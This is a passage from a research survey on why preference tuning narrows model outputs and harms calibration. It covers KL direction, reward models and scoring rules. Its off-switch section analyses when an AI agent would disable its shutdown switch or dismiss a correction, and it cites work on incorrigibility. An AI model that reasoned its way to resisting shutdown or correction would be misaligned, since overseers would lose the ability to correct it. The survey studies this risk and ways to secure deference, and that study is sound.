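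But the two penalties differed in more than the direction of the KL. The reverse-KL penalty applied to every question, including those the model still had to learn. The forward-KL penalty applied only to questions the model had nearly mastered, and it worked by rehearsing stored correct answers. The table can't show how much of the benefit came from rehearsal rather than from the direction of the KL.

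The runs with intermediate alphas are a fairer test, because they used the same division of questions and the same penalty weight as the forward-KL run. On Spider, the share of questions solved in 16 attempts rose from 80.1% at α = 0.2 to 82.5% at 0.5, 83.6% at 0.8 and 85.7% at 1. On Bird it rose less, from 69.1% to 71.6%. This suggests that the divergence has some effect of its own. However, the same weight can be a stronger constraint under one divergence than another, and the strength of the constraint also affected scores. Raising the weight of the Jensen-Shannon penalty from 0.01 to 0.2 increased the 16-attempt score on Bird from 68.1% to 72.4%.

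In a separate experiment, Li, Zhou and colleagues prepared a model that answered database questions in five styles. After training with a reverse-KL penalty, it answered mostly in one style, while training with a forward-KL penalty preserved more of the styles. If the styles were about equally accurate, the reverse-KL target would have kept them in their original proportions, so the collapse would be another case of training missing its target.

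### Variety and calibration

These experiments on proofs and database queries mainly measured whether a model could find a correct answer in many attempts. That is informative about variety but not calibration. A model that always gives the same correct proof has no variety but can be perfectly calibrated. A model that fails 256 times gets the same score whether it repeated one wrong proof with apparent certainty or tried 256 different ones.

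Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *CARE-RFT*, did measure calibration. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters on mathematics problems and tested them on the factual questions of TruthfulQA. For each question they drew ten answers and used the share that matched the most common answer as the model's confidence. This measure suits the mode-seeking argument well because a narrow spread of answers is high confidence by definition.

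They used three training algorithms, each with no penalty, with a reverse-KL penalty and with a modified penalty of their own. The results for GRPO on the smaller model were typical:

| Training | Mathematics | TruthfulQA | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 41.0% | 48.9% | 0.102 |
| GRPO without a penalty | 61.0% | 35.0% | 0.210 |
| With a reverse-KL penalty | 51.0% | 48.0% | 0.125 |
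| With the modified penalty | 60.0% | 46.5% | 0.132 |

Across both models and all three algorithms, the expected calibration error (ECE) was between 0.145 and 0.260 without a penalty and between 0.088 and 0.131 with reverse KL. The models started at 0.102 and 0.089. The reverse-KL penalty therefore preserved most or all of the calibration that the models lost without it. If reverse KL were the main source of overconfidence in these models, removing it should have lowered the ECE.

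This makes sense because the penalty compares the model with the reference model, not with the target. Pulling a model back towards a reasonably well-calibrated reference should help its calibration, whatever happens to the variety of its answers. The experiment compares a penalty with no penalty, so it doesn't show that reverse KL protects calibration better than forward KL would.

The modified penalty compares the model with a blend of 80% the model itself and 20% the reference, which caps the penalty for favouring any token at ln(1/0.8), or about 0.22. Like reverse KL, it is a KL averaged over the model's own output. It allowed nearly the full gain in mathematics while keeping the ECE at 0.132. This result removes much of the concern that the penalised model was better calibrated simply because it had learned less, having gained only 10 points in mathematics instead of 20.

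A higher ECE can reflect underconfidence as well as overconfidence. Li, Cao and colleagues also trained the smaller model, with no penalty, only on its incorrect answers, lowering their probability. Its ECE rose to 0.242, the worst result in that comparison, because the model became too unsure of correct answers. Training only on correct answers made the model overconfident and gave an ECE of 0.19. The same kind of reward can push confidence in either direction, depending on which samples the model learns from.

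Even where the model did become overconfident, narrowing may not have been the main reason. A model that loses factual knowledge but stays as confident as before becomes overconfident without any narrowing. Unpenalised GRPO lowered the smaller model's accuracy on TruthfulQA by 13.9 percentage points and raised its ECE by 10.8. In all six comparisons of an unpenalised model with its starting model, accuracy fell by more than ECE rose. Narrowing probably contributed, though, because average token entropy also fell sharply during unpenalised GRPO.

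## How a single reward score discards uncertainty about values

The experiments with other divergences took the reward as given. In preference tuning, developers have to build the reward from people's choices, and this step can discard uncertainty about values before anyone minimises a divergence.

### What the score gap records

The standard reward model, called a Bradley-Terry model, reduces the raters' choices to one score per answer. The gap between two scores shows how split the raters were, but not why they disagreed.

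Raters can split 80/20 between two answers for several reasons. They might all think the first answer is better but click the wrong one a fifth of the time. Four fifths of them might hold one moral view and the rest another, in which case each rater would make the same choice if asked again. Or the better answer might depend on something missing from the data, such as the rater's country. If each comparison is recorded as one anonymous choice, all three cases give the same reward gap. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) says that the Bradley-Terry model treats annotators as "interchangeable sensors of a single value system". It adds that when several annotators judge the same pair, developers typically keep only the majority's choice, which makes a 55/45 split look the same as a unanimous vote.

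### Hidden context and the Borda count

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects raters' choices but isn't an input to the reward model. It proves that a Bradley-Terry model fitted to unlimited comparisons of random pairs ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its average share of the vote against the others.

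For example, suppose 100 raters compare three essays on assisted dying. Essay A argues for legalisation, B sets out both sides, and C argues against it. Fifty-five raters rank the essays A, B, C from best to worst, and the other 45 rank them B, C, A.

| Essay | Share preferring it to A | to B | to C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (for) | – | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| B (both sides) | 45% | – | 100% | 72.5% |
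| C (against) | 45% | 0% | – | 22.5% |

A majority prefers A to each of the other essays, but B gets the highest score. If all three pairs are equally common in the data, the fitted score for B is 0.53 above A's. That gap predicts that 63% of raters prefer B to A, when only 45% do. With a beta of 0.1 and equal reference probabilities, the target distribution then makes B about 200 times as likely as A. If the raters had never seen C, the target would have favoured A by about 7 to 1. The earlier rule that tuning raises the raters' odds to the power 1/beta doesn't hold here, because giving each essay a single score can't reproduce all three splits.

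B may well be the best essay to show people, since nobody ranks it last. But the developers didn't choose this voting rule, and raters can exploit it. If A's 55 supporters falsely say they prefer C to B, B's average falls to 45% and C's rises to 50%, so A wins with 55%. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that Borda voting is known for this incentive to misreport.

The score also leaves out how much each rater cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college application chatbot that could mention the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students. Suppose the 80% of users with high incomes lose 1 unit of benefit from reading about it, while the other 20% gain 10. Mentioning the grant has an average benefit of 1.2, but 80% of users prefer an answer without it. If the low-income students gained only 2 units, the average would be −0.4, but every comparison would come out the same, so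 we can't tell from the comparisons which case is real. The paper proves that no algorithm can always recover the ranking by average benefit from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

A single score works better when the disagreement between raters is noise. If hidden context adds independent errors from the same distribution to every answer's value, the learned scores rank the answers by average benefit under mild conditions. The method is therefore reasonable when raters are careless, but it can fail when groups of raters want different things.

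### Point estimates and posteriors

A fitted reward model is a point estimate, so it gives the best-fitting scores but no measure of how well the data support them. A Bayesian would keep a posterior over reward functions, which would usually narrow as more comparisons were collected. This posterior would represent uncertainty about values, unlike Korbak and colleagues' posterior over texts.

Even with such a posterior, ordinary tuning would use only its mean. The tuning objective is linear in the reward, so averaging the objective over the possible rewards gives the same result as using the average reward. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) note in *The Off-Switch Game* that replacing uncertain rewards with their average is harmless in standard decision problems, but only if the agent can't learn more about the reward.

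Suppose a developer thinks two hypotheses about values are equally likely. Under one, answer A has a reward of 1 and answer B has 0. Under the other, A has 0 and B has 0.8. The average rewards are 0.5 for A and 0.4 for B. The developer could tune one model on these averages, or tune a separate model for each hypothesis and pick one of the two at random for each reply. If the reference model finds both answers equally likely, A appears this often under the target distributions:

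| Beta | One model, average reward | Two models, chosen at random |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.5% | 52.1% |
| 0.1 | 73.1% | 50.0% |
| 0.01 | 99.995% | 50.0% |

At a beta of 0.01, the model tuned on the average almost always gives A, although the developer still thinks the hypotheses are equally likely. For a flexible model, the direction of the KL divergence again makes no difference.

Tuning on the average makes sense if the aim is to maximise expected reward. Always giving A yields an average reward of 0.5, while an even mixture of A and B yields 0.45. But averaging assumes that rewards under both hypotheses are in the same units. If the second hypothesis used units half the size, B's reward under it would be 1.6, and the tuned model would almost always give B. It's unclear what would make the units comparable for two moral views. If the developer fitted a Bradley-Terry model to each group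 of raters, the units would depend on how consistently each group chose, so the more consistent group would have more influence.

Mixing the two models avoids the problem of units, because doubling all the rewards under one hypothesis hardly changes the mixture at a low beta. But it assumes that each hypothesis should get a share of the replies equal to its probability, which can exclude a good compromise. Suppose a third answer has a reward of 0.7 under both hypotheses. Its average reward is the highest of the three, so the model tuned on the average would almost always produce it. The mixture would almost never produce it, because each separately tuned model has a slightly better answer under its own hypothesis.

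### Methods that keep more information

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning (DPL), which gives each answer a distribution of scores. One version predicts a mean and a variance, and another assigns probabilities to a fixed list of possible scores. The spread represents variation due to hidden context, so it can remain wide even with unlimited data. The distribution is therefore not a posterior over reward functions, which would describe uncertainty due to limited data.

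One test of DPL used a data set in which some raters had judged which answer was more helpful and others which was less harmful, without telling the model which question each rater had answered. The version with means and variances detected that the data mixed two standards, since the answers explained only 53% of the variation in scores, compared with 89% on the helpfulness data alone and 77% on the harmlessness data alone.

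They also tested the reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The jailbreak rate below is how often the reward model scored the harmful answer above a safe one. The cautious versions score each answer by the 1st percentile of its distribution, which penalises answers whose distributions are wide.

| Reward model, trained on both kinds of data | Jailbreak rate | Accuracy on helpfulness |
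|---|---|---|
| Standard | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| DPL, mean and variance | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| The same, cautious | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| DPL, list of scores | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| The same, cautious | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Without the cautious rule, both DPL models did worse than the standard one, so keeping the uncertainty helped only when the scoring rule used it. The results also cover only reward models, not chatbots tuned on them.

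Halpern and colleagues use an ensemble of weighted reward functions. They call an ensemble pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of answers, the total weight of the functions that prefer one answer equals the share of annotators who prefer it. If 80% of annotators prefer one answer, the functions that prefer it should have 80% of the total weight. Halpern and colleagues prove that small ensembles can come close to pairwise calibration. In their construction, 25 functions are enough for a mean squared error of 0.01.

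In practice, they build the ensemble one model at a time, training each new model on the errors that remain. They trained eight reward models based on Llama-3-8B on each of four data sets, in which the majority's average share ranged from 63% to 84%. Ensembles of two to four models already had a lower calibration error on new prompts than any single reward function that always picks a winner could achieve. The gains levelled off at around six models.

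The baseline in that comparison is weaker than it sounds. When annotators split 80/20 on a pair, a reward function that always sides with the majority has a squared error of at least 0.04, while a Bradley-Terry model that predicts 80% has an error of zero. The ensemble's advantage is therefore over reward functions used to pick winners, which is roughly how tuning uses them when beta is small. Halpern and colleagues also say that matching annotators may be inappropriate on highly contested issues, where a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer.

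Matching how raters split on every pair of answers still doesn't determine how their full rankings are distributed. Suppose half the raters rank three answers A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. Every pair splits 50/50, and nobody ranks B first. If the raters were spread evenly over all six possible rankings, every pair would still split 50/50, but a third of them would rank B first. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, argue that developers need comparisons of three answers to deal with hidden differences between raters. In this example, asking raters to pick the best of three would distinguish the two populations.

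Other methods try to serve different groups of users without reconstructing the full distribution of views. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) replaces the single reward with one that can vary between users, because averaging over users gives inaccurate rewards and serves some subgroups badly. *Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (2024) treats each group's preferences as a separate objective and looks for models that can't be improved for one group without becoming worse for another. Both methods address differences in preferences, but a developer who knew every user's preferences exactly could still be unsure which values are right.

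### Matching preferences with a single score

Preference matching keeps the single score but changes the tuning target so that it reproduces the split in preferences the scores imply. Xiao and colleagues prove that, apart from terms that don't affect the optimum, the only added term that achieves this is an entropy bonus with a weight of exactly 1. In their most favourable comparisons, limiting the bonus to likely answers reduced the mismatch with the reward model by 29% for Llama-2-7B and 41% for OPT-1.3B. When they multiplied the Llama rewards by ten, the best reduction was 13%.

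In the Llama run with the 29% reduction, matching improved but entropy was lower, at 0.79 compared with 1.05 after standard RLHF. Figures this low are probably averages per token. The run's answers were more than twice as long as those from standard RLHF, so whole answers may still have varied more.

*Beyond RLHF* (2025) derives a similar entropy term by assuming that an ideal language model exists and that raters' choices reveal its probabilities. In its formula, the odds that raters prefer one answer to another equal the ideal model's odds of giving that answer rather than the other, raised to a power γ, which is usually set between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.5, an 80/20 split among raters implies that the ideal model would give the preferred answer 94% of the time. The paper proves that its corrected objective converges on the ideal model as the amount of data grows. But the developer has to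 choose γ, which is an assumption about what raters' disagreement means. A low γ may be right if the disagreement is mostly error, but a model meant to reproduce the raters' split needs a γ of 1.

### Why uncertainty about values could matter

In the two-hypothesis example, finding out which hypothesis is true before answering would raise the expected reward from 0.5 to 0.9. A system that has only the average rewards has no reason to ask. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues apply the same reasoning to whether a machine would let people switch it off.

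In the off-switch game, a robot's goal is to do what is best for a human, but it may not know what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the human decide. Suppose the robot estimates a 60% chance that the action is worth 10 to the human and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. Acting at once has an expected value of 2, and switching off has a value of 0. If the human knows the true value and decides rationally, the action goes ahead only if it is good, so deferring has an expected value of 6.

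A robot that keeps only the average of these beliefs is certain the action is worth 2. Deferring to a rational human is also worth 2, so the robot has no reason to prefer it. If the human makes the wrong decision 10% of the time, deferring is worth only 1.8, and the robot does better by disabling the switch. The uncertain robot would still defer to this human, because deferring would be worth 5. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that an agent that is overconfident about what people value "will be difficult to correct". They also find that too much uncertainty makes an agent less useful, and that this loss of usefulness grows with the number of actions it can choose from.

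*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) also finds that when the human is imperfectly rational, the robot will leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain. Uncertainty isn't sufficient, though. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) calls the original paper's assumptions about the robot's beliefs and the human's errors typically unrealistic, and works out the robot's choice for any beliefs and pattern of errors.

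A more serious objection is that the robot may be uncertain about the wrong things. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) constructs cases in which programmers' errors in the reward function remove the robot's incentive to obey a shutdown command. If the true values aren't among the possibilities the robot considers, it can dismiss the command as a human mistake. Carey recommends designs whose safety depends on getting less right, such as a single small, verified module.

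The incentive also disappears once the robot has nothing left to learn from the human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with another source of information might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself. *The Veto Variable* (2026) concludes that deference depends on both how well calibrated the robot is and what other information it can get. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) shows that a robot that knows things the human doesn't will sometimes avoid shutdown, even when the human is perfectly rational. Letting the two exchange a limited amount of information can make the robot defer less.

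These results all concern agents that calculate the expected value of their actions, and a chatbot tuned on a single score may not do that. Developers can also reward deference directly. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi makes deference a separate objective with strict priority over the task, so that accepting correction doesn't depend on the system being uncertain about its goal.

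## What a narrow spread of answers says about belief

Under Premise 4, a narrow spread of answers counts as overconfidence. That is right only if how often a model gives an answer roughly matches its confidence that the answer is correct. Training on text encourages something like this match, but rewarding a model for right answers does not.

### Four meanings of confidence

Researchers use "confidence" for at least four things. Output spread is how widely a model's probability is distributed over the answers to one prompt. Stated confidence is the certainty the model expresses in words or numbers. Researchers infer internal confidence from the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. They usually do this with a linear probe, a weighted sum of activations fitted to predict whether an answer is right. Finally, confidence can mean how narrow a posterior over parameters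 or values is. Ordinary training produces a single setting of the parameters, so a language model has no explicit posterior over them.

The spread of a model's answers can differ greatly from the percentages it states. *Speak vs. Know* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2026) had three models answer World Values Survey questions as a typical member of some country, and also asked them to state the country's answers as percentages. On 37% of questions, a model's most likely answer was not the one it gave the highest percentage. The entropy of real populations' answers averaged 0.77. The stated percentages were slightly too spread out, at 0.83 to 0.87, and the models' own answers were far too narrow, at 0.17 to 0.51. *BehaviorBench* (2026) finds that most general-purpose models describe a population better than they imitate it. Centaur-70B, a model specialised in human behaviour, showed the opposite pattern,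 ranking second when sampled and last when asked for a description.

Stated and internal confidence can differ too. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, fitted one probe to predict how often a model would answer a question correctly and another to predict the confidence it would state. In Qwen2.5-7B, the first probe's output correlated at 0.80 with actual accuracy, even though the prompt hadn't mentioned confidence. The two probes used almost perpendicular directions in the activations, but the two signals could still be related, because correlated activations can carry the same information in different directions. Miao and Ungar also shifted Llama-3.1-8B's activations, which raised its average stated confidence on mathematics problems from 45% to 86% in runs where it rated its chances without solving the problems.

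*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) reports a similar gap in a forecasting model. When the model stated 93% confidence, it was right 70% of the time. A probe of its activations was much better calibrated, but it had an advantage because researchers had fitted it to known outcomes. The probe and the stated confidence were about equally good at separating right answers from wrong ones, so the stated confidence seems to contain much the same information on a distorted scale.

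A model's internal confidence differs from the spread of its outputs. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) finds that activations contain information about confidence that the token probabilities lack. Token probabilities can also mislead when a model reasons before answering. Once it has written "so the answer must be Lyon", the next "Lyon" is almost certain, however uncertain the model was earlier. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) gives this as the reason answer probabilities were a poor measure of confidence in its experiments.

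A posterior can differ from all three of the other measures. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) uses a standard formula that splits the entropy of a prediction y for an input x into two parts:

$$H(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_\theta\bigl[H(y \mid x, \theta)\bigr] + I(y;\theta)$$

The first part is the uncertainty that would remain if we knew the parameters θ. The second comes from not knowing them. Suppose one coin is certainly fair, and another has either two heads or two tails with equal probability. For the next toss of either coin, a good forecaster would say heads half the time, state 50% confidence, and have activations from which a probe would read 50%. The entropy is ln 2 in both cases. It is all in the first part for the fair coin and all in the second for the trick coin, because one toss would show us which faces the trick coin has but teach us nothing about the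 fair one.

### Three hard cases

Suppose a model answers the income inequality question with "people split 55/20/15/10" every time. Its output has zero entropy, but the model isn't overconfident if the survey is accurate. *Position* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024), a roadmap for representing many viewpoints in AI, calls a reply "Overton-pluralistic" if it covers all the reasonable answers to a question. A model could give the same Overton-pluralistic reply every time.

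*Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani et al., 2026) shows that repeated sampling can miss alternatives that a model can produce. Puri and colleagues used RLVR to train an 8-billion-parameter model to give one diagnosis per reply, for patients whose symptoms fitted several conditions. Across three separate replies, about 62% of the diagnoses were distinct and 62% were correct, counting repeats. When they asked the same model for three diagnoses in one reply, 99% were distinct and 67% were correct.

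Suppose an adviser is 60% sure that the first of two options is better and always recommends it. She is right 60% of the time. If she instead recommended the first option 60% of the time and the second 40%, she would be right only 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), so always giving the same advice is reasonable. She would be overconfident only if she claimed to be more than 60% sure, or acted as if she were, for example by risking too much on the first option.

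The opposite case is a model that samples opinions in proportion to a survey. Its entropy equals the public's, which is 1.17 in the inequality example. A spreadsheet with a random number generator could do the same without having any view about inequality, and so could a model with a very firm view if its task were to imitate the public. Sorensen and colleagues call a model that matches a population in this way "well-calibrated" with respect to that population. The term describes how well the model represents the population's opinions, not what the model believes.

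### Measuring belief from samples

In *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, Keeling and Street (2024) think it plausible but unproven that language models have credences, or degrees of belief. Even if models have them, they doubt that current methods measure them reliably.

One of their objections concerns temperature, a setting that users can change when they sample from a model. As with a cold posterior, a temperature T raises every probability to the power 1/T. If a model gives the four inequality answers probabilities of 55/20/15/10, a temperature of 0.5 increases the first to 81%, and a temperature of 0.1 increases it to more than 99.99%. Changing the temperature doesn't change the model's parameters, so it presumably doesn't change the model's beliefs, if it has any.

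Keeling and Street suggest that the temperature used in training, usually 1, might be a non-arbitrary choice. That defence seems weaker for tuned models, because developers can build a low temperature into the model itself. If the reference model gives two answers equal probability, preference tuning at a beta of 0.1 aims for the raters' split raised to the tenth power, the same result as sampling from that split at a temperature of 0.1.

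Another objection is that token probabilities apply to words rather than to the propositions that beliefs are about. *Are language models rational?* (2024) treats this as the main obstacle to defining a language model's credences. If a model answers "Paris" 40% of the time, "It's Paris" 35% and "The capital is Paris" 25%, the entropy over strings is 1.08 nats, but the model always names the same city. Researchers can handle this case by grouping answers by meaning. That still leaves Keeling and Street's worry that nobody has explained why the frequency of an answer should track a credence, and the rewards used in training directly affect whether it does.

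### Why accuracy rewards don't produce honest probabilities

Suppose that, given all the information a model can use, answer A has a 60% chance of being right and B has 40%. The model gives A with probability q. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the expected reward is

$$0.6q + 0.4(1-q) = 0.4 + 0.2q$$

This keeps rising until q reaches 1, so the best policy is always to give A, whether A has a 51% or a 99% chance. The answers of a model that follows this policy therefore show which answer is more likely, but not how much more likely.

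A logarithmic score instead rewards the model with the log of the probability it gave to the right answer. The expected score, 0.6 ln q + 0.4 ln(1 − q), is highest at q = 0.6, where its derivative, 0.6/q − 0.4/(1 − q), is zero. With any number of answers, maximising this score minimises the forward KL from the true probabilities to the reported ones, so an honest report is still best.

Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a scoring rule strictly proper if only an honest report gets the best expected score. The logarithmic and Brier scores are strictly proper. The linear score, which is just the probability given to the outcome that occurs, is not proper. It corresponds to a right-or-wrong reward averaged over sampled answers, and it encourages forecasters to exaggerate the probability of the outcomes they think most likely. If we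 mark only the model's top answer, the rule is proper but not strictly so, because reports of 60/40 and 99/1 earn the same score and exaggeration is neither encouraged nor discouraged.

Pre-training and supervised fine-tuning maximise likelihood, which is equivalent to maximising the logarithmic score. They therefore reward accurate probabilities, but only about what text comes next. If 60% of the relevant documents repeat a misconception, the best possible next-token predictor repeats it 60% of the time.

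Adding a KL penalty doesn't make an accuracy reward proper, whichever direction the KL takes. In the 60/40 example, with equal reference probabilities, the optimal policies give A this often:

| Beta | Reverse-KL penalty | Forward-KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 88% | 81% |
| 0.01 | practically 100% | 98% |

A reverse-KL penalty with a beta of about 0.49 would give exactly 60%, but only by coincidence. If another question's answers had chances of 90% and 10%, the same beta would give 84% instead of 90%.

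*Narrow Decision Models* (2026) likewise predicts that a reward of 1 or 0 will cause overconfidence, because it rewards accuracy and isn't a proper scoring rule. It also describes a simple correction, which is to subtract the model's probability of the sampled answer from the reward. In the example, A then earns 0.6 − q on average and B earns 0.4 − (1 − q). The two are equal at q = 0.6, so training doesn't push q further.

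Damani and colleagues train a model to give an answer and state its confidence separately. The reward is 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared error of the stated confidence. They prove that the expected reward is highest when the model gives the answer most likely to be right and accurately states that likelihood. If an answer has a chance p of being right and the model states p, the expected reward is p − p(1 − p) = p², so more likely answers still earn more. The best policy is therefore that of the adviser who always recommends the first option and says she is 60% sure. A logarithmic penalty wouldn't work, because an answer with a 50% chance of being right, labelled 50%, would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, less than the 0 earned by a certainly wrong answer labelled 0%.

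A proper reward can still produce overconfidence if the training algorithm distorts it. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) used a logarithmic reward to train a very simple model to predict yes-or-no outcomes. Standard GRPO, which divides rewards by their standard deviation within each group of samples, drove the predictions to 1% or 99%. Without that division, the predictions were well calibrated.

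These results make premise 4 much weaker for tuned models than for base models. A base model has been rewarded for calibrated probabilities, at least about text, so the spread of its answers is some evidence of its uncertainty. After training on accuracy, we would expect a narrow spread whether the model was unsure or certain.

### When spread itself depends on the measure

Whether tuning narrows a model's output depends on how we measure it. In *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance*, Cheng, Tian and Xu (2026) compared base and tuned versions of three models on mathematics, coding, sentence completion and story writing. They sampled 100 answers to each of 100 prompts per task. One of their measures, the branching factor, is roughly the number of equally likely options the model has at each token. Another, canopy entropy, adds up the uncertainty over a whole answer,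 including uncertainty about where it ends.

The branching factor fell for every model on every task. Canopy entropy also fell on mathematics, coding and sentence completion, by between 27% and 97%. The results for stories were mixed:

| Model | Branching factor, base | Branching factor, tuned | Canopy entropy, base | Canopy entropy, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 4.03 | 2.11 | 445 | 454 |
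| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.24 | 3.07 | 1,320 | 471 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 8.68 | 2.16 | 692 | 892 |

Qwen's 2% increase is within the margin of error, but Gemma's 29% increase is not. Gemma's increase came from longer stories. Cheng and colleagues' figures imply that its average story grew from about 330 tokens to 1,120, which more than offset the fall in uncertainty per token from 2.1 to 0.8.

A long story can reword the same plot in many ways, so more total entropy doesn't necessarily mean more varied stories. Cheng and colleagues therefore also measured how far apart the answers were in meaning. At the same length and average uncertainty per token, tuned models' answers were less varied than base models'. But differences in token uncertainty were associated with much larger differences in meaning in tuned models than in base models. The study compares finished models, so it can't show that reverse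 KL caused any of these results.

### Disagreement, doubt and indifference

If a model favours legalising assisted dying in half its answers, the even split could represent at least three things. The public may be evenly divided, it may be unclear which side is right, or legalisation and prohibition may be equally good.

New information affects these cases differently. A bigger poll wouldn't remove the public's division, just as a larger panel wouldn't remove disagreement among raters. Someone unsure which side is right has a reason to hear another argument before deciding, but someone who knows that the options are equally good doesn't. We couldn't tell from the output alone which case we were looking at.

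*Beyond Human Judgment* (2025), which tests how well models identify the moral values expressed in texts, classes human disagreement as aleatoric uncertainty, meaning uncertainty inherent in the task, and the model's own variation across subjects as epistemic uncertainty. That may suit a labelling task. But if there is a truth about assisted dying, public disagreement about it isn't inherent in the same way, because a good argument might reduce it.

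Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if there is suggestive evidence for it or if a significant share of people agree with it. A popular view with no evidence therefore qualifies, as does an unpopular view with good evidence. This is a sensible rule for deciding which views to mention, but a model can't use it to decide how much to believe any of them.

### Calibration without an answer key

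Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. For them, calibration has its usual meaning, so 70% of the moral claims that a model holds with 70% confidence should be true. We can't measure this without knowing which moral claims are true, but we can check some of what it requires. The probabilities of "this is permissible" and "this is not permissible" should add up to one, and harmless rewording of a dilemma shouldn't change them. These checks detect only incoherence, so a model could pass them all and still be wrong about every moral claim.

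A realist can also treat disagreement as evidence. On conciliatory views, people should become less sure when equally informed and careful people disagree with them, while on steadfast views they may stay confident if their reasons are good. So realists who accept the same 55/45 split among experts can still differ about how unsure they should be.

Anti-realists give several answers. Error theorists think that every claim that something is morally wrong is false, so on their view a calibrated model would give "assisted dying is wrong" a probability of zero. Relativists tie moral truth to the standards of a person or a society. On some versions of relativism, 70% confidence is a forecast of what that person or society would endorse after careful reflection, which researchers could partly test.

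Expressivists think that moral judgements express attitudes such as disapproval instead of describing facts. They have to explain how being unsure that something is wrong differs from mildly disapproving of it. A person can be certain that a white lie is slightly wrong, and very unsure whether abortion is gravely wrong. Expressivists have proposed ways to draw this distinction, but it's unclear what would count as a correct answer when measuring calibration.

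Philosophers who study moral uncertainty ask how someone should act when they give some probability to each of several moral theories. One proposal, called My Favourite Theory, is to follow the most probable theory. Another is to maximise expected choiceworthiness, which weighs each theory's verdict by its probability and by how much the theory takes to be at stake. The second proposal has the same problem of units as averaging rewards across moral views. Other philosophers reject the whole approach and hold that what people ought to do depends on which moral theory is true, not on how probable they think each theory is.

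Under both proposals, someone with serious doubts can give the same advice every time. Suppose an adviser thinks an act is 75% likely to be harmless, with a value of 1, and 25% likely to be gravely wrong, with a value of −10. Its expected value is 0.75 − 2.5 = −1.75, so if she maximises expected choiceworthiness, she will always advise against the act, although she thinks it is probably harmless.

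## Calibration of tuned models on factual questions

Factual questions have known answers, so researchers can measure whether tuned models are overconfident and at what stage of training this begins. If mode-seeking training is the cause, overconfidence should appear only once preference tuning introduces a reverse KL, because the supervised fine-tuning before it minimises a forward KL.

### Early findings

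Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) found in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* that large pre-trained models gave well-calibrated probabilities for multiple-choice answers. A model tuned with RLHF looked badly calibrated, but raising its temperature largely fixed the problem. Temperature divides all of a model's log-odds by the same number, so it can help only if tuning has exaggerated the model's preferences without much changing their order. The sharpened target predicts this kind of exaggeration. If the reference model finds two answers equally likely, a temperature of 10 would exactly undo the effect of a beta of 0.1. Raising the temperature would not restore an answer that training had removed altogether.

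OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) plotted confidence against accuracy before and after tuning. The pre-trained model's calibration on exam questions was close to perfect, and the tuned model's was clearly worse.

*On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (2023) found that instruction tuning, which is supervised fine-tuning on examples of instructions and responses, generally weakened calibration too. In almost all its experiments, more training steps made calibration worse. Longer pre-training improved calibration, which suggests that the small size of the instruction data sets caused the decline. This was an early sign that a model can become overconfident without any reverse KL.

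### Why base models are calibrated

Pre-training scores a model only on its next-token predictions, so it isn't obvious that the model should be calibrated about the meaning of a whole answer. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, tested this by drawing 50 answers to each question and grouping those that meant the same thing. They took the share of answers in the largest group as the model's confidence. They ran more than 650 experiments on mathematics and trivia, with models of half a billion to about 70 billion parameters. Nearly all the base models that answered directly were well calibrated, and the small ones did as well as the large ones. Many of the tuned models were poorly calibrated, and these were usually overconfident.

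Nakkiran and colleagues propose that pre-training tends to produce calibrated models because a miscalibrated model could easily lower its training loss. Suppose a model gives its top answer 70% probability on a set of questions where that answer is right 60% of the time. If there is one alternative answer, its average loss is 0.696. Lowering the 70% to 60% throughout would reduce the loss to 0.673, and pre-training would probably produce such a simple improvement. But the model can make this adjustment only if it can predict, before it starts writing, how often it will end up giving each answer.

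A model that reasons step by step often can't predict this, and base models did lose their calibration when they reasoned through mathematics problems. They became underconfident, because the most common answer was almost always right but only a modest share of the samples gave it.

The theory applies to any training with the next-token loss, so supervised fine-tuning should also preserve calibration on questions like those in its training data. The theory does not cover RLHF, DPO or RLVR, which use other objectives.

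### Confident errors before and after tuning

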